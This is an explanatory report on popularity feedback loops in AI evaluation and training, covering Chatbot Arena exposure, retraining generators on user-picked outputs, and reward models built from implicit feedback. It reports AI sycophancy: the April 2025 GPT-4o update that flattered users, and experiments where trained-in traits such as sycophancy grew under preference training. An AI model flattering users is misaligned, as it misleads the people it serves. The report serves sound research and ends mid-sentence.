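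These peaks are also weak evidence that a high rank brings exposure. GPT-4.5 had come out the day before, and enigma was unreleased and had no public rank, so Arena may have been showing them often because they were new. But newness can't explain all differences in exposure, because on March 19, Meta's unreleased model "gaia" appeared in 27 of 151 battles, while Allen AI's OLMo 2 32B, also new that month, appeared in 5.

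A developer can also get more exposure by entering more versions of a model. Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased models from Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They asked the models who had trained them, so a few of these attributions could be wrong. When Cohere went from one test version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

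Models lose nearly all their exposure when Arena retires them. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models. This modest difference adds to the inequality in exposure.

Individual models don't seem to keep an early lead the way songs did in Music Lab. A Google model reached the top of the leaderboard on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took over the next day. Any lasting advantage belongs to developers, who can use data from one model to train the next.

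### Does training on Arena data help?

To estimate the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters on about 166,000 examples each. They varied only the share that came from Arena battles and filled the rest with Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

They then had each model answer the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a test that Arena's researchers built from difficult user prompts. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The researchers also gave the models MMLU, the multiple-choice exam:

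| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, and the best model was about as good as Llama on these prompts. Almost three quarters of the gain came with the first 30%, so additional data seems to help less. Singh and colleagues believe that some large developers have 5 to 10 times more Arena data than the experiment used, and that it therefore underestimates the possible advantage.

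Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's scores correlate 98.6% with Arena's human rankings. But that correlation is for existing models, and it could be weaker for a model trained on Arena data. For example, the model might learn a style that the judge, GPT-4o, rates higher than people do.

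The source of the gain is also uncertain. If the Arena examples included answers from stronger chatbots, the model may have improved by imitating them. A developer that receives only prompts would have to find good answers elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU results as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned to do well on Arena's prompts without improving in general. MMLU isn't a very good test of this, because practice at answering users' requests has little to do with a multiple-choice exam. Requests from users of another chatbot would have been a better test.

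Repeated prompts are more direct evidence that Arena data could give a developer an advantage on Arena. Of the December 2024 prompts that Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. LMArena estimated that around 70% of prompts each month were new. In July 2025, it made its filter for very common prompts stricter, and the filter now excludes about 10% of votes from the scores, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This reduces the benefit of memorising common questions.

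Whether the advantage is unfair depends partly on what the leaderboard is for. If a model trained on Arena prompts gives Arena's users better answers, its higher score is correct. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) accepts this kind of training but objects to unequal access, and proposes that Arena publish all its data. This would reduce the inequality more directly than limiting how much each developer can collect, because developers would keep the data they already have under a limit, and rich companies could still buy human judgements elsewhere. LMSYS had held back most of the data because it worried that developers would tune their models to the test.

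### Picking the best of several versions

Private testing can also affect scores without any training. If a developer tests several versions and publishes only the best, its score will on average be too high, because the winner was probably a bit lucky. For $N$ equally good versions, Singh and colleagues approximate the expected boost as

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score. After 3,000 votes, $\sigma$ is about 6.3 points, so 50 versions give a boost of almost 18 points. The approximation runs a little high, and the exact answer is about 14. Arena's own estimate was 11, so the two sides are fairly close on the effect of luck.

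Arena disagrees more with Singh and colleagues about versions that really differ. In their simulation, testing 20 such versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that finding the better model is a benefit of testing. Cohere entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is consistent with chance.

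This kind of luck fades as new people vote, but it could briefly make a model look like a leader and lead to extra battles for it. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it tested anonymously as preliminary until they receive enough votes after release.

### An unbiased score from unequal exposure

In July 2025, Arena began weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pairing appears. This is a form of propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that Arena showed a given pairing.

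An example with simple win rates shows what the weights can do. Suppose a new model plays 900 battles against a leading model and wins half of them, and plays 100 against a small lab's model and wins 80. Its raw win rate is 530 out of 1,000, or 53%. If the two opponents should count equally, the right figure is the average of 50% and 80%, or 65%. Weights fix this:

| Opponent | Battles | Wins | Weight per battle | Weighted battles | Weighted wins | Prompts for the opponent's developer |
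|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 900 | 450 | 0.56 | 500 | 250 | 900 |
| Small lab's model | 100 | 80 | 5 | 500 | 400 | 100 |

The weighted win rate is 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. This score is less precise because it depends so heavily on the 100 battles against the small lab's model. The standard error rises from about 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points. Arena likewise reported wider margins of error and more ties in the ranking after the change.

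The weights don't change the last column, so the leading model's developer still has nine times as many prompts as the small lab. If it uses them to build a model that people like more, an unbiased score will show the improvement, including the part that came from having more data. Arena can therefore truthfully say that sampling doesn't bias its scores, even though developers have very unequal opportunities to improve them.

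Reweighting a model's old battles by how often they appeared also can't supply results from battles that never happened. In Singh and colleagues' data, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that Arena retired early has few results on the kinds of prompts that became common later.

### What Arena does now

Arena typically gives every public model the same chance of appearing, but makes adjustments. One example, given in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, is sampling new or leading models more often. An apparently later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits this example and mentions only leaderboard integrity and user experience, so it is unclear whether Arena still favours leading models.

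The equal-chance rule covers only public models. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so unreleased models can appear in up to 80% of battles. Arena shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. Its current policy no longer includes a 20% limit or a promise to publish the same data later.

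An unreleased model can get a great deal of exposure. An anonymous image model that appeared in August 2025 quickly became the most-voted model in Arena's history, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026). Google released it two weeks after it appeared.

Some data now comes from direct chats, in which users pick a model themselves. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting the votes. It found that people favoured the answer on the left, a form of position bias, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena corrects the scores for both effects. Like the weights, these corrections make the ranking fairer but don't change how many prompts each developer receives.

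Developers can also pay for data, whatever their rank. Arena relied entirely on gifts in 2024, but LMArena's *AI Evaluations* describes a service, sold since September 2025, that provides evaluations with samples of user feedback. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. Arena also has a financial stake because it sells services to the labs it ranks.

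In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models built from millions of user preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. If popular models supplied most of the answers in that data, the reward models may be less reliable on other kinds of answers, even if each vote is a fair comparison.

Nobody seems to have published each developer's share of battles for 2026, so it is unclear whether exposure has become more equal since Singh and colleagues' study. Arena has released its past leaderboards as a public dataset, which may make a new estimate possible.

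A developer could also test the value of Arena data with real voters by training two otherwise matching models, one on its Arena data and one on the same amount of chat data from elsewhere, and entering both anonymously. If the first scored clearly higher after several thousand votes each, that would be good evidence for the last step of the loop. The answers in the two datasets should be of equal quality, since otherwise the test might only show that one dataset had better answers to imitate.

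## Generators retrained on the outputs that users choose

Nobody has shown with real voters that training on votes helps a developer's next model do better on Arena. Researchers have studied a simpler loop in more detail, in which a model produces several candidates, people pick one, and the next model trains on the picks. The competing items in this loop are types of output, such as pictures of planes, and a type's exposure is the number of candidates of that type that people see.

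*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) gives Midjourney as a real example. The JourneyDB dataset collects the pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge, one out of four for each prompt, and other developers can train image generators on it.

### Picking one of K candidates

Ferbach and colleagues give each output $x$ a reward $r(x)$ and extend the Bradley–Terry formula from two candidates to $K$:

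$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

In the model, users' choices depend only on the candidates. Users look at all of them equally and don't know what anyone else picked, so the model includes no position bias or herding.

Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of output $x$ among everything that generation $t$ of the model produces. If the next generation learns to reproduce the picks exactly, then

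$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = \text{average of } \frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + \text{sum of } e^{r} \text{ over } K-1 \text{ rivals}}$$

where the average is over random rivals from the current model. The factor $H$ is larger for outputs that people like more. It is always below $K$ when people have a choice, so with four candidates no output can become four times as common in one round. With a single candidate people have no choice, $H$ is 1 for everything, and the shares stay the same.

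Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K} \times \frac{\text{variance of } e^{r}}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward among the original model's outputs. The average therefore keeps rising until all remaining outputs are equally liked. In the long run, the model produces only the outputs with the top reward. Outputs that tie for the top keep their original proportions, so some variety survives if people are truly indifferent. But even a slight preference is enough to eliminate the less-liked output eventually.

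Retraining a generator on the outputs that users choose is closely related to ordinary training with a reward model, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that when users choose from a very large number $K$ of outputs, $t$ rounds of choosing and retraining have the same effect as reward training with a penalty of weight $1/t$, so each extra round lets the model move further from the original.

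### From an even split to 74% in three rounds

Suppose a generator makes two types of picture, A and B, and people who see one of each prefer A by 2 to 1. Each user sees two candidates. If a share $p$ of the output is type A, both candidates are A with probability $p^2$, and the user sees one of each with probability $2p(1-p)$. A's share in the next generation is

$$p^2 + \frac{2}{3} \times 2p(1-p) = \frac{p(4-p)}{3}$$

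Starting from 50%, A's share rises to 58%, 66% and 74% in the first three rounds, and to 98% after ten. A third of the people who see both types would still choose B, but by then fewer than 5% of pairs contain a B. Users' choices and retraining are enough to cause this concentration, even though nobody copied anyone else or overlooked a candidate at the bottom of a page.

A's share grows faster with more candidates. In the first round, it rises from 50% to 58% with two candidates, 63% with four, and almost 67% with a very large number.

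The result can change if the service also displays earlier winners more often. Suppose it makes each type's share of the candidates proportional to the square of its share of the last round's picks. A type that won 58% of the picks would then make up 66% of the candidates. The table shows A's share of the output with and without this rule:

| Display of candidates | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
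|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the model's output | 50% | 58% | 66% | 74% |
| Earlier winners shown more | 50% | 58% | 74% | 92% |
| Same mix as the model's output | 40% | 48% | 56% | 65% |
| Earlier winners shown more | 40% | 38% | 34% | 26% |

If A and B start with equal shares of the output, showing the more popular one more often only speeds up A's win. But if A starts at 40%, B takes over, even though people prefer A by 2 to 1. Under this rule, B wins whenever it starts with more than about 58% of the output. Without the rule, users' choices alone make A win from any starting share above zero.

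### When the people who pick disagree

The basic theory assumes that all users have the same preferences. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) replaces the single factor $H$ with a weighted average of two factors, one for each of two groups with different preferences. If 60% of users in the example above prefer A by 2 to 1 and the other 40% prefer B by 2 to 1, A's share settles at 80% when there are very many candidates, because people who want a B can nearly always find one. With only two candidates, A's share slowly rises to 100%. More candidates can therefore preserve a minority preference when users disagree, even though they speed up concentration when users agree.

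Who chooses the outputs also matters. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of rated AI images, that its raters were mostly from rich Western countries. A reward model trained on those ratings then helped select images for LAION-Aesthetics, a widely used image dataset.

Developers usually filter outputs before the public sees any. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models this as two selections per round. The model's owner first picks outputs and retrains the model on them. The public then picks from the new model's outputs, and those picks return to the data pool. A type of output that the owner rarely picks gets little exposure, even if the public would have liked it.

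Some users may also pick dishonestly, for example to damage a competitor's model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, find that the loop can tolerate this if the dishonest picks still broadly agree with what honest users like. If the dishonest picks go against what honest users like, the average reward can fall from round to round. Adding real data doesn't solve this, because it pulls the model towards the mix of types in the real data rather than towards what honest users want.

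### Mixing in real data

Developers rarely train only on picks. If a share $\eta$ of the training data consists of picks and the rest comes from a fixed reference set, such as real photographs, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H(x)$$

In the example with two candidates and a 2 to 1 preference for A, a reference set split evenly between A and B gives these long-run results:

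| Reference data in the training set | A's long-run share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 51% |

Even a little reference data keeps B from disappearing, but keeping the split nearly even takes a lot. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still ends up higher than in the reference data, so developers can keep some variety and still benefit from people's choices. They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the reference set, as long as the outputs users pick make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, or less than a quarter with four candidates, as on Midjourney.

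Experiments tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships, with an image classifier in place of human users. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, the classifier's scores determined which 2,500 to keep, and the generator trained on those. When the reward was the classifier's estimated probability that an image showed a plane, the output collapsed to planes within ten rounds.

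In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The class shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier recognises some classes more confidently than others. Human votes could have a similar side effect. If people reward pictures that look clear, they may unintentionally favour subjects that are easy to draw clearly.

When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward rose before levelling off. The loop was stable even though picked images made up the other third, well above the share for which the proof guarantees stability. If the 50,000 images competed in separate groups, each pick came from 20 candidates, and the proof would cover the loop only if picks made up less than 5% of the data.

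The loss of variety might be hard to notice from individual images. In all three tests, the generated images improved on a measure of how closely they resembled real ones.

### When tastes follow the model

People may come to like what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the loop. They describe users' tastes by a list of numbers $w$, one for each feature of an image, and the reward of an image is how well its features match $w$. After each round, tastes move a little towards the model's average output:

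$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta \times \text{average features of the new model's output}$$

When a model is retrained only on the outputs users choose, any type of output can provably take over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' tastes. This is known as "winner lock-in". If tastes are fixed, a head start doesn't affect which type wins, so drifting tastes have a similar effect to giving earlier winners more exposure.

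Another experiment ran the loop on CIFAR-10, with a formula in place of real users. The generator made 10,000 images a round and trained on the formula's 5,000 picks. When the simulated users initially favored planes, planes went from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially favored cats, the output moved towards cats. With 90% reference data, all ten classes stayed close to equal from either starting point.

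These runs are weak evidence that drifting tastes matter. The simulated users wanted only planes from the start, and their tastes moved 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so fixed tastes would probably have given almost the same result. The researchers also report that changing $\beta$ mainly affected how fast tastes drifted, and that the model locked in either way.

Wei and colleagues' proof that reference data leads to a single stable outcome also applies to few practical cases. With the settings they used, the proof holds only if user-chosen outputs make up less than about one in ten billion training examples. They acknowledge that this bound is conservative, and the experiments suggest that far less reference data is enough.

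Their method for choosing reference data is more useful. A platform lists the types it wants to protect, sets a minimum share for each, and estimates what an example of each type costs to collect. The method then finds the cheapest reference set for each of many values of $\eta$. The reference data alone must supply the minimum shares, in case users never pick a protected type.

In a test, the researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, although users initially wanted planes. They set made-up costs of 25 to 30 for each protected image and 1 for a plane or car:

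| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Smallest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each class | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal numbers of each class | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The chosen set met the target with about a third less reference data than the larger equal set, but it protects only the listed classes. If reference data make up 33% of the training set, each protected class needs about 24% of the reference data to reach 8% overall. The four protected classes then take up 97% of the reference data, leaving essentially none for birds, cats, deer and dogs. The method suits a platform that knows which types it might lose, but it could harm types that nobody listed.

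### When the users change

A model can also affect who supplies the data. If it serves one group badly, people in that group may leave, and the next training set will contain fewer of their prompts. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, simulated this with language models that continue news articles, reducing the share of prompts from left-leaning articles from 40% to 22% over three rounds. They imposed the reduction themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that users would leave.

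After each round, they asked the model to continue 1,000 articles, half from each side, and used a classifier to count the right-leaning continuations. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Text used | Before the loop | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the previous model | real articles | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Continue from the previous model | model's own output | 55.9% | 71.4% |
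| Restart from the base model | real articles | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Restart from the base model | model's own output | 55.9% | 64.9% |

The prompts shifted by the same amount in every row, so the shift can't explain why the model's own output led to a larger increase than real articles. The shift also seems to have had little effect, since the right-leaning share for Llama 2 7B reached 74.0% with it and 74.6% with new prompts that kept the group shares constant.

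Keeping all the earlier data, including the original articles, slowed the increase in bias in the news task but did not reverse it. Wang and colleagues had more success with a method that generates extra responses for the shrinking group and keeps those that are fluent and close to the real continuation. Of the five methods they compared on news, this one reduced the bias the most.

A smaller gap between groups isn't always an improvement. In a maths version of the experiment, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems shrank, but overall accuracy also fell.

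### Why repeated fine-tuning often amplifies little

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that training a model on its own output usually doesn't amplify its tendencies. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or a superstitious belief in luck, and then trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

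When the models trained on documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Amplification was also rare when they trained on chat answers. It usually didn't recur when the researchers repeated a run with a different random seed, and in one case none of ten repeats reproduced it. With more training data, traits tended to stay at the same level, in some runs for 20 rounds. When a trait grew, the text often became incoherent, and one model with the luck trait eventually wrote almost only emojis.

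Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, gave a different result. In each round, the researchers labelled the latest model's answers as preferred over the original model's, then trained the latest model further. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, and the answers often stayed fairly coherent, although sentences became much shorter. When the researchers restarted training from the original model each round, the growth mostly disappeared.

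Most of this is compatible with the theory of Ferbach and colleagues. In the document and chat trials, nobody chose between candidates, so $K = 1$ and the formula predicts no change. Imperfect copying could explain why traits often faded. Each new model started from the original one and saw a limited number of examples, so some of the original behaviour probably came back, much as if the training data had included reference data.

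The DPO trials did involve selection, because the labels always favoured the model with more of the trait. Restarting probably stopped the growth because a short round of training can move a model only so far. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, a trait can keep growing even with restarts, but this assumes that each new model learns the picks perfectly.

The selection criterion also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues tried DPO on their news task too, choosing the preferred answers by fluency alone. The right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3%, and the text became more fluent. By contrast, the trait grew in Roe and colleagues' work, where the labels rewarded it directly. A developer who retrains on user votes should therefore worry most about traits that voters reward, such as flattery.

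The rise in political bias without any selection is harder to reconcile with Roe and colleagues' results. The threshold may explain part of the difference, because the increase after restarting from the base model was only 9 points, although the two scales aren't equivalent. The news models also started with unequal data from the two sides. And their text became less coherent, so the classifier may have misjudged continuations that no longer resembled the articles it was trained on.

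Real people did not pick the outputs in any of these experiments. A better test would ask people to choose from sets of candidates, then train one generator on their picks and an otherwise identical one on random candidates from the same sets. If only the first generator lost variety over several rounds, people's choices would be the cause, whereas if both did, the problem would be training on generated data.

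### Reference data and unseen items

Reference data work somewhat like random promotion, which moves little-seen items higher in a list. Both keep some space for things that popularity would otherwise exclude. Without that space, a type that has vanished from a generator's output can't return, because the update multiplies its current share, which is zero. Similarly, a post that nobody sees can't collect votes.

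But reference data enter the training set without a vote, so they preserve a type whether or not people like it, and the developer learns nothing about its appeal. Showing users some candidates from the reference set and letting them choose would be closer to random promotion.

In the two-type example, suppose one of the two candidates always comes from a reference set split evenly between A and B, the other comes from the current model, and the next model trains only on the picks. If A's share is $p$, its next share is $p/2 + 1/3$, which settles at 67%, the rate at which people choose A over B when they see both. If people preferred B by 2 to 1 instead, A would settle at 33%. Adding the same reference set to the training data in equal amounts, without putting it to a vote, holds A at 58%, which understates people's preference for it.

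How well either approach works depends on where the reference set comes from. If a developer built the set by selecting popular web pages or highly rated images, it will keep the model close to what was already popular, and types of content that never got exposure will still be missing.

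## Correcting likes and copies for missing feedback

A developer who already has the votes can't change what people saw, but can try to repair the data. One simple repair, used in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, is to discard pairs in which the earlier comment had the higher score. A more ambitious method is to estimate which feedback is missing and allow for it in training.

Feedback can be missing because a person never saw an item, or because they saw it and did nothing. In the recent work on chatbots, researchers address the second cause by estimating the propensity to give feedback, which is the chance that a user who has read an answer reacts to it. They do not model an answer's position in a list or how many people it reached.

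### What an uncopied answer means

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose ImplicitRM, a way to train reward models on things users do anyway, such as copying or liking an answer. It starts from a simple rule:

$$\text{copy} = \text{satisfied} \times \text{active}$$

Both terms are 0 or 1, and an active user is one who would copy an answer if it was good. A copy therefore proves that the user was satisfied, but a missing copy is only weak evidence of dissatisfaction. People who ask a factual question may paste the answer into a document, while people who are just chatting rarely copy anything, even if they enjoy the conversation.

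The rule puts every answer in one of four groups, and three of them look the same in the data:

| Group | Satisfied | Active | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | yes |
| Negative and active | no | yes | no |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | no |
| Negative and passive | no | no | no |

ImplicitRM estimates two probabilities from the text of the prompt and the answer: $y$, the chance that the user is satisfied, and $t$, the chance that the user is active. If the user did not copy the answer, the chance that they were satisfied anyway is

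$$w = \frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

Suppose $y$ is 60% for both a factual answer and a chatty reply, but $t$ is 80% for the factual answer and 10% for the chatty reply. If the user copies neither, $w$ is 23% for the factual answer and 57% for the chatty reply. The lack of a copy is therefore strong evidence against the factual answer but almost no evidence against the chatty reply.

For a copied answer, $w$ is 1. The reward model then learns by minimising the average of

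$$-\left[\,w \ln y + (1-w)\ln(1-y)\,\right]$$

so each uncopied answer counts partly as a good example and partly as a bad one. A second objective of the same form trains the estimate of $t$. At each step, the program calculates the group probabilities from its current estimates, holds them fixed while it adjusts both estimators, and then calculates them again.

Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective a developer would use if they knew every user's true satisfaction. The proof requires the group probabilities to be correct. The derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to be active.

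### Two explanations for the same copies

The first condition is hard to meet, because the copies depend only on the product $yt$. If users copy 20% of some kind of answer, 80% of them may be satisfied and 25% active, or 25% satisfied and 80% active. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish these cases.

The two objectives are also symmetric, and both estimators have the same architecture, so the formulas don't determine which of the two outputs is satisfaction. Something else has to determine this, such as what the underlying language model has already learned about good answers, and the proof doesn't cover that.

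Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes have a similar problem even though they include negative feedback. Suppose 1,000 answers receive 20 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, so that 25% of the votes are positive. If 800 of the answers satisfied their users, 2.5% of the satisfied users voted, compared with 30% of the dissatisfied ones. If only 200 did, the rates were 10% and 7.5%. The same votes are therefore consistent with a true satisfaction rate of either 80% or 20%.

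Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured the effect of missing feedback by simulating thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chatbot answers with quality scores from GPT-4. The plain average of the votes was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models with only vague assumptions about response rates were off by 22 to 33 points, while a model with rough prior knowledge of the rates was off by 4 to 13.

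They say that an operator can learn this from any feedback channel by looking at how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. That seems optimistic, since thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up by three to one in both cases above. An operator could learn the response rates more reliably by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied and following up with those who don't reply.

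### Tests with simulated silence

ImplicitRM's tests also used simulated users. Wang and colleagues took three datasets with complete ratings: HelpSteer, which rates helpfulness; UltraFeedback, which has overall scores from GPT-4; and PKU-SafeRLHF, which rates how harmful an answer is. They split each dataset at its median rating into good and bad answers, then hid some of the good labels. They left the test sets complete so they could check the reward models against the original labels.

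The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count silence as a "no" | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best other method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three datasets, but existing methods also achieved most of its improvement over counting missing feedback as a "no". On another measure, average error size, the rival method SelectMix beat it on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

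By default, the researchers trained small networks on top of a frozen language model already trained as a reward model. That earlier training could have helped ImplicitRM tell satisfaction from activity. But the method also worked with general-purpose models, raising $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.48 to 0.75 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.61 to 0.81 with Qwen3-32B.

The correction matters most when few satisfied users respond. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM outperformed counting silence as a "no" by about 0.65 when 10% of the good labels were visible, but by only 0.10 when 90% were. Real feedback is often even sparser. According to Morandi and Viswanathan, the share of interactions with explicit feedback is often below a few percent.

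A bigger weakness is how the researchers simulated missing feedback. They made every satisfied user and half of the dissatisfied ones active, then hid good labels at random to reach the share they wanted. Dissatisfied users never copy anything, so their activity doesn't affect the data, and all the missing feedback comes from the random hiding. That hiding seems to have given every good answer the same chance of losing its label. If so, the tests left out the difference between factual questions and casual chat that ImplicitRM was designed to handle.

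Wang and colleagues interpret one of their ablations as evidence that the propensity to act, $t$, varies between answers. When they froze the estimate of $t$ and trained only the estimate of $y$, $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. But $R^2$ could also fall if $t$ were the same for every answer and the frozen estimate were wrong.

They did measure the effect on trained models. They used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two chatbots, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for 20 steps. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged whether their answers to harmful requests were safe:

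| Test | Qwen2.5, silence as "no" | Qwen2.5, ImplicitRM | Qwen3, silence as "no" | Qwen3, ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83.8% | 92.6% | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| StrongReject | 90.1% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 98.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 88.3% | 80.9% | 89.7% |

ImplicitRM also beat the best rival by 2 to 4 points in each case. This is decent evidence that ignoring missing feedback can make a finished chatbot worse. But the judge counts any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 100%. The researchers did not test whether the chatbots remained helpful. They also did not train a chatbot with a reward model that had seen all the labels, which would have shown how much of the damage ImplicitRM repaired.

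### Real thumbs-up votes and GPT-4o

The best-known case of real votes changing a chatbot is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believes the added thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

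Before launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update based on the users' reactions and began to withdraw it on April 28, three days after completing the rollout. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

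The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish an ablation, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the votes contributed.

The episode is evidence that votes can affect a model's behaviour, but not of a popularity feedback loop. OpenAI does not say that users saw each other's votes or that popular answers got more exposure. A tendency to vote for agreeable answers is enough to explain the votes' part in the episode.

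Correcting for missing votes might not have helped either, because if users are more satisfied when a chatbot flatters them, even a perfect estimate of everyone's satisfaction would reward flattery. ImplicitRM is designed to recover what users liked, and a developer has to decide separately whether that is good to train on.

### Wrong labels and rare ones

ImplicitRM treats every copy as a sign of satisfaction, although people sometimes click by mistake. CausalRM (Wang, Pan and colleagues, March 2026), which shares some authors with ImplicitRM, allows for wrong labels as well as missing ones. It assumes that users respond mostly to answers they feel strongly about. It reports gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, compared with at most 15.3% and 10.5% for ImplicitRM. These percentages also depend on how badly the uncorrected model did in each study, so they don't show that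 CausalRM is the better method.

The basic correction for wrong labels is easy to write down. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a satisfied user's label comes out negative and $\nu$ the chance that a dissatisfied user's comes out positive. Then

$$\text{true positive share} = \frac{\text{observed positive share} - \nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If 55% of labels are positive, $\mu$ is 10% and $\nu$ is 20%, the true share is 50%. If both error rates are 45%, the denominator is only 0.1, so the correction multiplies any sampling error in the observed share by ten.

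The developer still has to know the error rates. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *CleanRM*, an October follow-up by an overlapping group, that noisy feedback alone generally isn't enough to estimate these rates. They add a small set of clean labels, which a developer could get from experts or by having several people judge the same answer. This makes the method more credible, but it loses some of the appeal of using only free user feedback.

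CausalRM corrects for missing labels with *inverse propensity weighting*, which Arena also applies to its battles. This method weights each observation by $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of observing it. In CausalRM, $p$ is the chance that a user gives feedback on an answer. The same method can correct for exposure if $p$ is the chance that a user sees an item. For example, if a site shows an item to 5% of its users, each vote for it counts as twenty votes.

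Suppose a site has 10,000 users, shows an item to a random share of them, and 20% of those who see it vote for it. If everyone saw it, it would get about 2,000 votes. The table shows how well weighting recovers that number:

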